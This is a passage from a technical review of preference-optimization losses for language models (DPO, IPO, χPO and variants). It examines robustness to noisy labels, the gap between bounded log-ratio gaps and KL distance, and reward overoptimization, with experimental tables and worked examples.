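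| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 59.8 | 56.2 / 55.4 | 54.0 / 50.1 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 51.1 / 51.8 | 46.1 / 50.6 | 44.7 / 49.6 |
| Llama 2, Reddit summaries | 56.8 / 54.2 | 42.4 / 50.8 | 35.2 / 51.6 |

With the original labels, DPO leads in five of the six rows. With some labels reversed, IPO leads in seven of the twelve comparisons, and by an average of 1.6 points over all twelve. That average lead comes from Llama 2 on Reddit summaries, where DPO lost more than 21 points at 40% noise and IPO lost fewer than 3. Without that row, IPO trails by 0.6 points on average. With Mistral on the same summaries, IPO lost more than DPO. The squared loss can evidently protect a model from wrong labels, but it does not do so reliably.

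Smaller experiments are no kinder to IPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed. The true reward of its reviews, with a maximum of 1, ended at 0.82 under IPO and 0.88 under DPO. IPO's scores were steadier, at 0.82 to 0.85 over five checkpoints, while DPO's ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. The authors' own method, rDPO, reached 0.99 throughout. It corrects the DPO loss for an assumed error rate ε:

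rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × DPO loss with the given label − ε × DPO loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over the noisy labels, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For a single pair, though, no finite gap minimizes it. Chowdhury and colleagues derive gradient weights which imply that, at ε = 0.4, the push towards a wider gap never drops below 80% of its initial strength. The most successful method in this test therefore restrained individual gaps less than DPO does, and relied on correct labels outweighing wrong ones across many similar pairs.

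Another variant, cDPO, has a logistic loss with a finite target. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains that cDPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and trains the model to a fixed distance from the reference. The target gap is log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β, or 22 at ε = β = 0.1. A finite target does not seem to be enough to prevent overfitting to wrong labels, because cDPO does not consistently beat DPO when labels are noisy. It ended at 0.83 on the film reviews, below DPO. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it trailed DPO in all three columns for Mistral on UltraFeedback, by 24 points at 40% noise, though it beat DPO in most of the noisy-label comparisons for Llama 2.

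Which method does better can also depend on the measure. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* describes tests of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. IPO ranked held-out pairs correctly more often than DPO did, by 3.8% on average across noise levels. But with no reversed labels, its answers won 50.8% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, against 54.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, IPO did slightly better than DPO when trained on the original labels and worse when 40% of them were reversed. IPO seems to have overfitted less to the pairs without writing better answers. One reason the two measures can diverge, according to Wills and colleagues, is that a model can rank a pair correctly while both answers lose probability. The accuracy of implicit rewards also predicted win rates poorly in other experiments.

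IPO's advantage should be largest when labels are consistent, which is the case that motivated it, rather than when they are wrong. *PORT* (2024) provides a test with consistent labels. It created rejected answers by corrupting digits in worked solutions to school mathematics problems, so the chosen answer was reliably better. After each method was tuned separately, DPO solved 58.9% of the test problems and IPO 56.4%. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models for two passes through 86,000 pairs of solutions to arithmetic puzzles. IPO's accuracy varied less with β than DPO's, which would matter to a developer who can do little tuning, but neither method did much to help the model generalize.

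*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compared DPO, IPO and rDPO over five training passes, using labels from people and from much smaller models. It measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the same model's answer before preference training. The table gives these percentages for DPO, IPO and rDPO, in that order, averaged over three datasets.

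| Source of labels | OPT-13B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4 / 58.3 / 56.3 | 73.7 / 74.6 / 73.5 |
| Small model | 57.9 / 57.9 / 55.5 | 74.8 / 73.7 / 74.6 |
| Small model, weighted by its confidence | 60.3 / 61.5 / 62.7 | 75.6 / 77.2 / 77.3 |

In the first two rows, DPO and IPO differ by at most 1.1 points, even though five passes should give DPO more opportunity to overfit than one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the averages hide larger differences in both directions. With OPT-13B and small-model labels, IPO led by 6.1 points on Anthropic's dialogues and trailed by 3.8 on Reddit summaries.

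The test is also a poor measure of robustness to noise. Small models trained by the method behind the second row agreed with people on only about 52% of the Anthropic pairs, hardly better than chance. Such labels still did about as well as human ones, which suggests that the score depends little on label accuracy. The starting models also differed, because Afzali and colleagues first trained each one on the answers that its own labels marked as better.

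### The objection to a uniform target

In the third row, pairs on which the small model had low confidence received less weight, and IPO slightly outperformed DPO. The labels in that row also came from a more accurate annotator, so the weighting may not fully explain the result. The result is still relevant to the objection that IPO's target ignores the strength of each preference. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) contrasted IPO's fixed margin with one that varies from pair to pair.

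Hyung Gyu Rho develops the objection in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. IPO's target amounts to a reward difference of one half for every pair, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people would prefer the chosen answer 62% of the time. IPO therefore overfits hard pairs, where the true preference rate is below 62%, and underfits easy ones, where it is higher.

This objection is right for a model that fits each labelled pair separately, which is the situation that IPO was meant to handle. It is less damaging when a model generalizes across similar pairs, because the labels of close calls then conflict and partly cancel out, as in the earlier example with 80% agreement.

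Rho's alternative, MADPO, trains a reward model first and uses it to reweight the DPO loss. This widens the target on hard pairs and narrows it on easy ones. He tested it on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 3 Flash judged 1,000 held-out cases twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. At sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO and by 31 to 35 points against DPO. Rho concludes that IPO's uniform regularization is too rigid for this task.

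Rho's ablation suggests another explanation. Widening the targets on hard pairs alone gave a net lead of 80 to 83 points over the untrained model, against 42 to 45 for plain DPO. Narrowing the targets on easy pairs alone gave only 48 to 52. Rho says that IPO also amplifies hard pairs and dampens easy ones, so it should have benefited from both changes. The successful versions differ mainly in allowing wider gaps, and he likens the effect to that of a lower β.

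All the methods in the comparison may therefore have held the model too close to the reference, IPO most of all. Rho tuned β over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method. In his notation, IPO needs about a quarter of DPO's coefficient to regularize as strongly as DPO early in training, so matching DPO at 0.01 would take about 0.0025, well below the range he searched. IPO's large deficit could then reflect underfitting caused by the choice of coefficients rather than a flaw in uniform targets. Rho also cautions that he tested one model family on one task.

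## Why a bounded gap does not bound the distance from the reference model

Contrary to the third premise, limiting the gaps on training pairs does not limit the KL distance. Even if IPO works exactly as intended and every training pair ends at its target gap, the model could still be far from the reference, because the KL distance depends on every answer the model might write, while the loss depends only on differences between answers in the data.

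### Three answers and one training pair

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset has one pair, in which a labeller chose A over B. At τ = 0.5, IPO's target gap is 1/(2τ) = 1. Because the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model meets the target whenever it makes A e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as B, whatever probability it gives C.

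| Probabilities of A, B and C | Log-ratio gap | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.49, 0.18, 0.33 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.073, 0.027, 0.90 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99 | 1 | 1.04 |

All four models have an IPO loss of zero, and at any given β they have the same DPO loss. Yet the KL distance in the last row is about 14 times the distance in the second row.

The distances in the table are small only because the reference gives C a probability of one third. A model that always writes one particular answer has a KL distance of −log(the reference probability of that answer). If the answer is 100 tokens long and the reference gives each token a probability of 0.1, the distance is 230. A target gap of 1 between two other answers does not prevent this.

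Training on an actual dataset constrains only the gaps between answers that someone compared. If it limited the gap between every two possible answers, it would also limit the distance from the reference model. Probabilities add up to one under both models, so at least one answer has not gained probability, and its log-ratio is at most zero. If no gap exceeds G, then no answer's log-ratio exceeds G, and neither does the KL distance, which is an average of log-ratios. At the exact optimum of the IPO objective, no gap exceeds 1/τ, so the KL distance is at most 1/τ.

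The loss allows the outcome in the last row, but training need not reach it. If the model has a separate score for each answer, as in the bandit experiments, gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference, it reaches probabilities of 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C, with a KL distance of only 0.08. A language model uses the same weights for every answer, so the update also changes the probability of C, in a direction the loss does not control.

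### What the data would have to cover

The example puts numbers on a case in the appendix of the IPO paper, which Azar and colleagues use to show why their uniqueness theorem needs training answers that cover everything the reference can give. In their proof, they write the loss as a function of one score per answer. It is a sum of squared score differences plus linear terms, so it curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all the scores, which doesn't change the model's probabilities. If the source never produces C, however, C's score drops out of the loss, and changing that score alone changes the model's probabilities but not the loss.

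The theorem also assumes the exact average loss over the source, which would require unlimited data. A finite dataset can leave the model undetermined even if its source could produce every answer. Each comparison links two answers, so fixing the relative probabilities of k answers takes at least k − 1 comparisons that connect them all. A chat dataset with one pair per prompt connects only two answers for each prompt and leaves the others unconstrained.

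Rafailov and colleagues formalized this problem in 2024. They represent the model as a list of log-ratios, one for every combination of prompt and answer. Each training pair becomes a row of a matrix, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by the list gives the gaps. DPO is then a logistic regression on these rows, and IPO is a least-squares regression on them. The matrix has far fewer rows than columns, so it is rank-deficient, meaning that many different lists of log-ratios produce identical gaps.

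Their proposition states that the loss has infinitely many minima that place probability on answers outside the data, provided that two conditions hold:

- Some change to the log-ratios of the answers in the data leaves every gap unchanged.
- Every prompt has at least one possible answer outside the data.

The proof lowers the probability of answers in the data along such a direction and gives the lost probability to unseen answers.

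The first condition always holds, because lowering the log-ratios of all the answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves every gap unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider it harder to satisfy and illustrate it with contradictory labels. In their example, one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B each have a probability of one half, and equally low in the limit where C has all the probability. Contradictory labels matter here only because DPO has no finite minimum without them. The proposition applies to IPO even when the labels are unanimous.

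### The tree-shaped toy problem

The proposition shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues built a small imitation of text generation in which a model makes three moves, choosing among three actions each time, so it can produce 27 sequences. The model was a recurrent neural network, which shares weights across sequences as a language model does. They first trained it to imitate three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them using DPO, IPO or the hinge loss SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

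Under all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. Both the chosen and the rejected sequence in the training pair could become much less likely. The pattern was similar across the values of β. At β = 0.5, IPO's target gap in this paper's notation is only 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen sequence by about 7, but probability still moved away from the training pair.

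The results varied too much between runs to rank the losses. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the chosen sequence kept a substantial share of the probability. Three repetitions gave noisy and differing results, and the IPO and SLiC runs were noisy too. Rafailov and colleagues see this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. They also used a single pair to exaggerate the scarcity of data. A language model trained on tens of thousands of pairs has more opportunity to learn what good answers have in common, although it also has vastly more possible answers.

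Some loss of probability among the chosen answers is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before preference training. The average log-ratio of those answers is then approximately

−KL(reference ‖ trained)

This average is minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction, taken over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. It starts at zero and cannot become positive, so any movement away from the reference tends to lower the chosen answers' average log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as this average fell and declined only later, so a falling probability for chosen answers is by itself a poor sign of overoptimization.

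Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why weak regularization might make the problem worse. One can interpret a model trained by these methods as estimating the value of continuing with each possible next token. Each estimate depends on the estimated values of the tokens that could follow, including tokens that never follow in the data. When β is small, the calculation comes close to taking the highest of those values, so a single overestimate can raise the estimated value of a whole sequence. They did not test this interpretation separately from the other explanations.

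### Penalizing the data or the model's own answers

*Generalized Preference Optimization* compares the regularization in these losses with the KL penalty. Near the reference model, every smooth loss in the family has two main parts. One favours wider gaps in the direction of the labels. The other is a penalty, a constant times the average of ½ × gap² over the training pairs. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws from one source, this average equals the variance of the log-ratio over that source. The KL distance is instead the mean of the log-ratio over the trained model's own answers.

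A variance on one set of answers and a mean on another seem to have little in common, but their gradients match, up to a constant factor, when the pairs come from the current model. The gradient of the KL distance is the average, over the model's own answers, of

log-ratio(y) × ∇log π(y)

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction of weight change that makes answer y more likely. The gradient of the squared penalty contains the same products, plus cross terms that multiply the log-ratio of one answer by the direction for the other. When the answers are sampled from the model, the directions average to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the cross terms vanish on average. On a fixed dataset, the cross terms generally remain.

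Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, worked out the result for pairs drawn from the reference model. The gradient of the penalty is then proportional to the average, over the reference's answers, of

[log-ratio(y) + KL(reference ‖ trained)] × ∇log π(y)

A descent step using only the second term would lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and the effect would grow as the model moved further. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty itself shifts probability to answers outside the reference's distribution. This seems too strong, because the first term offsets the second on average. KL(reference ‖ trained) is minus the mean log-ratio over the reference's answers, so the bracket measures how far each answer's log-ratio is from that mean. The penalty evens out the log-ratios of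 answers in the data, but it does not reverse a drop they all share. In the three-answer example, A and B can both become 67 times less likely (from the second row of the table to the last) while the penalty stays at 0.5.

Tang and colleagues also found a failure that does not depend on missing answers. In their counterexample, each answer is a number. The reference distribution has three humps, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the training answers come from three narrower humps at randomly chosen positions. The model is the reference distribution shifted by c, which is the only parameter that training can change. Both the KL distance and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has local minima far from there. Gradient descent on the penalty could therefore stop at a model far from the reference. Tang and colleagues needed at most five random attempts to construct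 such a case.

All the distributions in the counterexample cover the whole line, so none of them excludes any answer. The uniqueness theorem does not apply here because it rules out extra local minima only for models that can adjust each answer's probability freely, and this model has a single parameter. Language models have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers than that.

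Tang and colleagues trained 700-million-parameter T5 models on summaries of Reddit posts and recorded the squared penalty and the KL distance throughout training. With IPO at large β, the penalty stayed low and the KL distance moved with it. At small β, the penalty grew quickly and the KL distance followed it much less closely. Because training starts at the reference model, the penalty is most informative about the KL distance early in a run.

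Even in that better-behaved region, limiting the penalty was an imprecise way to limit the KL distance. Both varied by a factor of about 100, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL distance from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL distance as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true only in absolute terms. A developer could still use the penalty as a rough guide there, but a small absolute increase in it can accompany a much larger increase in KL distance.

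In a comparison of loss functions, most kept the KL distance slightly steadier than DPO's logistic loss did. In a related experiment, the squared loss also gave a lower median KL distance than the logistic loss at large β, but the difference nearly disappeared at small β. The third premise is therefore a reasonable approximation while the model stays near the reference, but it becomes unreliable under weak regularization, where the argument for a squared loss most depends on it.

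### When the model cannot express the right preferences

Even unlimited data that covers every answer does not guarantee a good result. Each setting of a model's weights defines a set of implicit rewards, and DPO selects the setting whose implicit rewards best predict the labels. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the case where no setting matches the true rewards behind the labels. The outcome then depends on which pairs are common in the dataset.

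Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise A's probability relative to C's only by lowering the probability of B, the best answer. If most comparisons are between A and C, fitting the labels raises θ, which brings the average reward below 1.

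Gopalan and colleagues tested this first with 50 comparisons between A and C and five for each of the other pairs, then with ten for every pair. The table shows the resulting probabilities of A, B and C, and then the average reward. AuxDPO is their own method.

| Method | 50 of 60 comparisons between A and C | Equal numbers of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32; reward 0.90 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31; reward 1.17 |
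| IPO | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33; reward 0.97 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33; reward 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30; reward 1.20 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30; reward 1.20 |

With the unbalanced data, both DPO and IPO made the best answer the least likely and ended with a lower reward than the reference model. IPO moved less from the reference model, so it lost less reward with the unbalanced data and gained less with the balanced data. This is expected from stronger regularization and does not suggest that IPO's loss is better at moving the model in the right direction.

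Both failed models are close to the reference, with a KL distance of about 0.05 for DPO and 0.003 for IPO. A tight limit on the distance would therefore have reduced the harm but not produced an improvement. With an accurate reward model, two-stage RLHF would not lower the average reward in this setting, because it optimizes the reward over the model's own answers.

During training, AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward. A constraint lets the offsets absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express, which would otherwise distort the weights. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on MMLU-Pro questions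 instead, it scored 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

After training on UltraFeedback, IPO's exam accuracy was 4.6 points higher than DPO's, a larger advantage than the toy example suggests. But exam accuracy does not measure how far either model had moved from the reference, so the result is not evidence for the third premise. AuxDPO reserved about 81 gibibytes of memory on most of the eight processors used, compared with 26 for DPO.

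### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) change the regularization more directly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a model away from answers the data barely cover, and they replace it with a mixture of KL and the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities, while the chi-squared divergence is based on the average of the ratio itself.

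The difference is large for answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose a model gives an answer 10% of the time and the reference gives it one time in a million. The ratio of the two probabilities is 100,000, so this answer adds about 1.2 to the KL distance but 10,000 to the average ratio.

The resulting method, χPO, changes a single line of DPO. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, write the change as follows, where u is the trained-to-reference ratio of an answer:

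DPO compares log u for the two answers

χPO compares u + log u for the two answers

The extra u makes large increases in probability unnecessary. In the earlier example with 80% agreement and β = 0.1, if the rejected answer keeps its reference probability, DPO makes the chosen answer about a million times more likely than it is under the reference model, while χPO makes it only about 12 times more likely.

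The extra term also separates the two models at the start of this section, which have the same loss under DPO and IPO. The difference in u + log u between A and B is 1.93 for the model that gives C a probability of 0.33, and 1.01 for the model that gives C 0.99. χPO's logistic loss is lower for the first model, so it favours keeping probability on the answers in the data. Ties can still occur when the labels for A and B contradict each other, because χPO's loss is then lowest whenever both answers have the same ratio, and C can again have any probability.

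Huang and colleagues support χPO mainly with a proof about how much data it needs. They measure how well the data cover a policy (a way of answering) by that policy's average trained-to-reference ratio. The number of labels χPO needs to do nearly as well as a given policy depends only on that policy's coverage, whereas guarantees for methods like DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. χPO can therefore do nearly as well as the best well-covered policy, and it should never be much worse than the reference. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both answers in every pair come from the reference, which many chat datasets do not satisfy.

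Huang and colleagues also examined a simpler remedy, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO so that the model keeps assigning probability to answers like the reference model's. Earlier work proved similar guarantees for this combination, but only under a convexity condition that language models do not meet. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail without that condition. They also compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, but did not compare it with IPO.

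Zhou and colleagues then combined χPO with a different squared loss from IPO's. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a preference and its label. Unlike IPO's loss, it cannot exceed 1, so a single wrong label has limited influence on the total. Apart from a cap they place on the predicted reward difference, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of a label, so squaring the error does not by itself create a finite target gap. They prove that their method tolerates corrupted labels, but the proof does not measure how much a trained language model's answers improve.

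### Importance sampling and fresh answers

Nguyen and colleagues keep the original loss but multiply it, for each pair, by the product of the pair's two trained-to-reference ratios. This gives more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to write than the reference, and less to pairs it would rarely write. The technique is called importance sampling, and it uses existing answers to estimate an average over the answers the current model would write. If the trained model and the reference can produce the same set of answers, the weighted penalty has the same gradient as the KL distance, up to a constant factor.

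One experiment compared the gradients in a bandit with four actions, using reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. It varied β from 1 down to 0.05, where the optimal model chooses the second action more than 99.9% of the time. At large β, the gradients of both the weighted and the unweighted penalties pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. As β fell, the unweighted penalty's gradient turned away from the KL gradient and could even point the opposite way, so that a small step to reduce the penalty would increase the KL distance. The weighted penalty's gradient stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient throughout.

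Multiplying the ratios of whole answers can produce extreme weights, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights. This makes training more stable but the estimate less exact. In their language-model experiments, the weighted losses overoptimized less than the ordinary direct methods and performed better than other regularized variants. The benefit was clearest under weak regularization, consistent with the bandit results.

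Weighting cannot supply answers missing from the dataset. In the three-answer example, once C has a probability of 0.99, the weight of the pair A and B is about 0.0002. The only pair in the data therefore has almost no influence on training when the model has moved furthest from the data. The theorem avoids this situation by assuming that pairs come from the reference model, which would eventually produce comparisons involving C.

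Online training adds the missing answers to the training data. If the model starts to write C, C appears in the next batch of pairs, and a labeller or reward model can judge it. The squared penalty then also applies to answers the model gives. This takes more work, because the developer has to generate new answers throughout training and get a judgement on each.

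## Win rates when regularization is weak

Limiting the gaps is least reliable when β is small, so experiments at small β are a demanding test of IPO. The main evidence for IPO comes from the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. Win rates rose and then fell under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC, but IPO models stayed closer to the reference at the same β, and at the largest size their win rates hardly fell. It is less clear that the squared loss explains these results, because the same β does not give the same amount of regularization under each loss.

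### The experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning on summaries, they trained each model for one pass through 92,000 training pairs. They used three losses and seven values of β, which makes 63 combinations across the three model sizes.

The researchers evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model from each run. Each model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset. The researchers randomly swapped the order of the two summaries because judges can favour a summary for its position.

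A win rate near 50% measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two checkpoints could be due to chance, so most of the evidence comes from patterns that recur across many runs.

### When the win rate peaks

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL distance up to a point and then fell. A smaller β generally led to a larger KL distance, so the most weakly regularized runs tended to end well past the peak.

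At 6.9 billion parameters, most of the weakly regularized runs had their highest win rates after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL distance kept growing. A full pass took about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came after about 180, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The 1B and 2.8B models also tended to decline after the first quarter, whichever loss they used.

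Because win rates peak early, a run's final model may be much worse than an earlier checkpoint, which a developer who had saved it could use instead. Comparing only the final models therefore favours the loss that moves the model more slowly, even if both losses reach the same peak.

Overoptimization depended heavily on model size. Under every loss, the 1B models reached much higher KL distances than the larger models at the same β, and their win rates were low and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B models overoptimized less, with little or no overoptimization under IPO. IPO's finite target was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization in the 1B models, even though they were trained with the same loss and range of β as the 6.9B models.

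One possible reason larger models decline later is that a model trained by a direct method also serves as its own reward model. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, larger reward models allowed the language model to be optimized further before its true quality fell. A larger Pythia model may likewise learn a more accurate implicit reward. If so, the frontier models of late 2026 might decline later still, but three sizes below 7 billion parameters are weak evidence for this. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models.

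### What the fitted curve adds

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues had used for gold scores, in which d is the square root of the KL distance. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL distance, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

If the win rate were quadratic in the KL distance, it would fall after the peak as quickly as it had risen. A quadratic in d, plotted against KL distance, rises steeply and falls more slowly, and the logarithmic formula behaves similarly. The data therefore support a fast rise and a slow fall, but they are not evidence for the logarithmic formula in particular.

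Two curves that fit the measured range equally well can give very different predictions of how much damage further training would do. Suppose that the win rate peaks at a KL distance of 10. Under the logarithmic formula, the whole gain has disappeared at a distance of about 74. Under a quadratic in d with the same starting point and peak, it has disappeared at 40.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Two measures that don't require generating and judging answers at every checkpoint were of little use for finding the peak win rate in this study. They were the loss and the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer first.

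For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The loss was also a poor predictor of the win rate, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation. A change to the model can improve its ranking of two answers in the data while moving probability to worse answers outside the data. DPO's loss then improves, but the win rate falls.

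A version of the earlier three-answer example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose that labellers always prefer A to B and B to C, the dataset contains only comparisons of A and B, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The table gives the win rate against an answer sampled from the reference model, counting identical answers as half a win.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Log-ratio gap between A and B | Win rate |
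|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.18, 0.33 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 1.4 | 23% |

The second model has the lower DPO loss at any β, and the lower IPO loss if the target gap is 2. Both models rank the training pair correctly, so they have the same ranking accuracy on it.

Sampling all the training pairs from the current model does not fully solve the problem. According to *Preference learning made easy*, DPO's loss can still improve when the win rate does not, and even when neither the win rate nor the distance from the reference improves.

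Developers therefore have to sample and judge answers from several checkpoints, including some from early in the first pass. This can be expensive, because reducing the standard error of a win rate from 3 points to 1 takes about 2,500 prompts instead of 256.

### Whether the squared loss explains IPO's advantage

Rafailov and colleagues interpret IPO's lower KL distances as support for Azar and colleagues' argument that a fixed margin enforces the KL constraint more effectively. IPO did keep models closer to the reference at the same β, which supports part of that argument. But near the start of training, the same β regularizes IPO two or four times as strongly as DPO, depending on which form of the IPO loss the runs used.

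Using the same seven values for both losses therefore regularized IPO more strongly than DPO. Some of DPO's worst runs may have no IPO counterpart, because matching them would take a smaller IPO coefficient than any in the sweep. The 6.9B IPO models could have avoided a decline because they never went far enough to pass the peak, and a more strongly regularized DPO might also have avoided one.

The judge also adds uncertainty, because people labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries. Some of the decline could come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences that grew as training continued. Swapping the order of the summaries does not correct for this.

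In a later experiment, the ranking of two models depended on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that penalizes length. They compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The length-penalized model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one when a reward model judged the answers (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when a model from the GPT-4 family did (58.0% against 71.1%).

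The original study also mostly covers one task. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. They again found overoptimization, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to Pythia or to Reddit summaries. But they ran this check only with DPO and SLiC, so it doesn't add to the evidence that IPO declines less.

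Even with these limits, the study shows that overoptimization occurs without a separate reward model and that a squared loss does not rule it out. It also gives developers who cannot tune β a reason to prefer IPO. If they pick a small β without testing it, the trained model is likely to stay closer to the reference with IPO, and in the largest models tested, such a choice did little harm.

### Later experiments with DPO

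Nguyen and colleagues also revisited the Reddit task in 2025. They used one gold reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to label the training pairs and judge the results, which removed the mismatch between labels and judge. They trained the same 3B model for two passes at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds.

At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as the KL distance grew. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term or a length penalty did not prevent the decline. The early peak therefore also occurs with a different model family and judge, and it does not depend on a disagreement between the judge and the labels. These experiments compared only versions of DPO, so they do not measure how IPO performs relative to it.

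They do show that a logistic loss can avoid the decline, so a finite target gap is not necessary to prevent it. Neither χPO nor DPO with importance weights overoptimized at β = 0.01. As training made the answers in the data less likely, their weights shrank and the updates faded. The model stopped at a KL distance of about 30, which had an effect like early stopping but required no evaluation data to choose the stopping point.

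### Later experiments with IPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that IPO can overoptimize on another task. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and varied the coefficient for each loss separately, down to 0.003 for IPO. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.

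Under both DPO and IPO, the average rating fell once the KL distance became large enough, so IPO's target does not prevent a decline when the coefficient is small. The decline was moderate in absolute terms, with averages for all versions of the two methods between about 6.3 and 7.2.

They chose coefficients of 0.05 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO as the best balance between quality and KL distance, with an IPO target of 1/(2β). Tang and colleagues' approximation, which holds near the start of training, implies that DPO at 0.05 should resemble IPO at 0.0125 in this notation. The tuned coefficients are about as far apart as the theory predicts, although the tested values were too widely spaced to confirm the exact ratio. A comparison at equal coefficients would have put at least one method well away from its preferred setting.

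Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried changing the reference during training, either by replacing it with the current model every 512 steps or by blending the current model's weights into it at every step. Models trained in these ways received higher ratings at large KL distances than models trained against a fixed reference, and their best ratings were also higher.

Replacing the reference loosens IPO's limit. At a coefficient of 0.01, the target gap is 50, but the gap returns to zero whenever the current model becomes the reference. Training can then widen the gap relative to the original model by up to another 50. If IPO helped mainly by limiting the total gap, replacing the reference should have made the answers worse.

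The table compares models trained with a reference replaced every 512 steps against models trained with a fixed reference. It shows the percentages of 500 test cases that the first model won and lost according to GPT-4, leaving out ties.

| Task and model size | DPO, won / lost | IPO, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 2.8B | 39.8 / 36.8 | 45.4 / 32.2 |
| Dialogue, 6.9B | 39.6 / 37.4 | 41.0 / 38.8 |
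| Dialogue, 12B | 39.4 / 34.2 | 36.0 / 36.4 |
| Reddit summaries, 2.8B | 47.4 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 44.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 6.9B | 49.4 / 41.0 | 52.5 / 38.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 12B | 42.0 / 45.6 | 47.4 / 38.2 |

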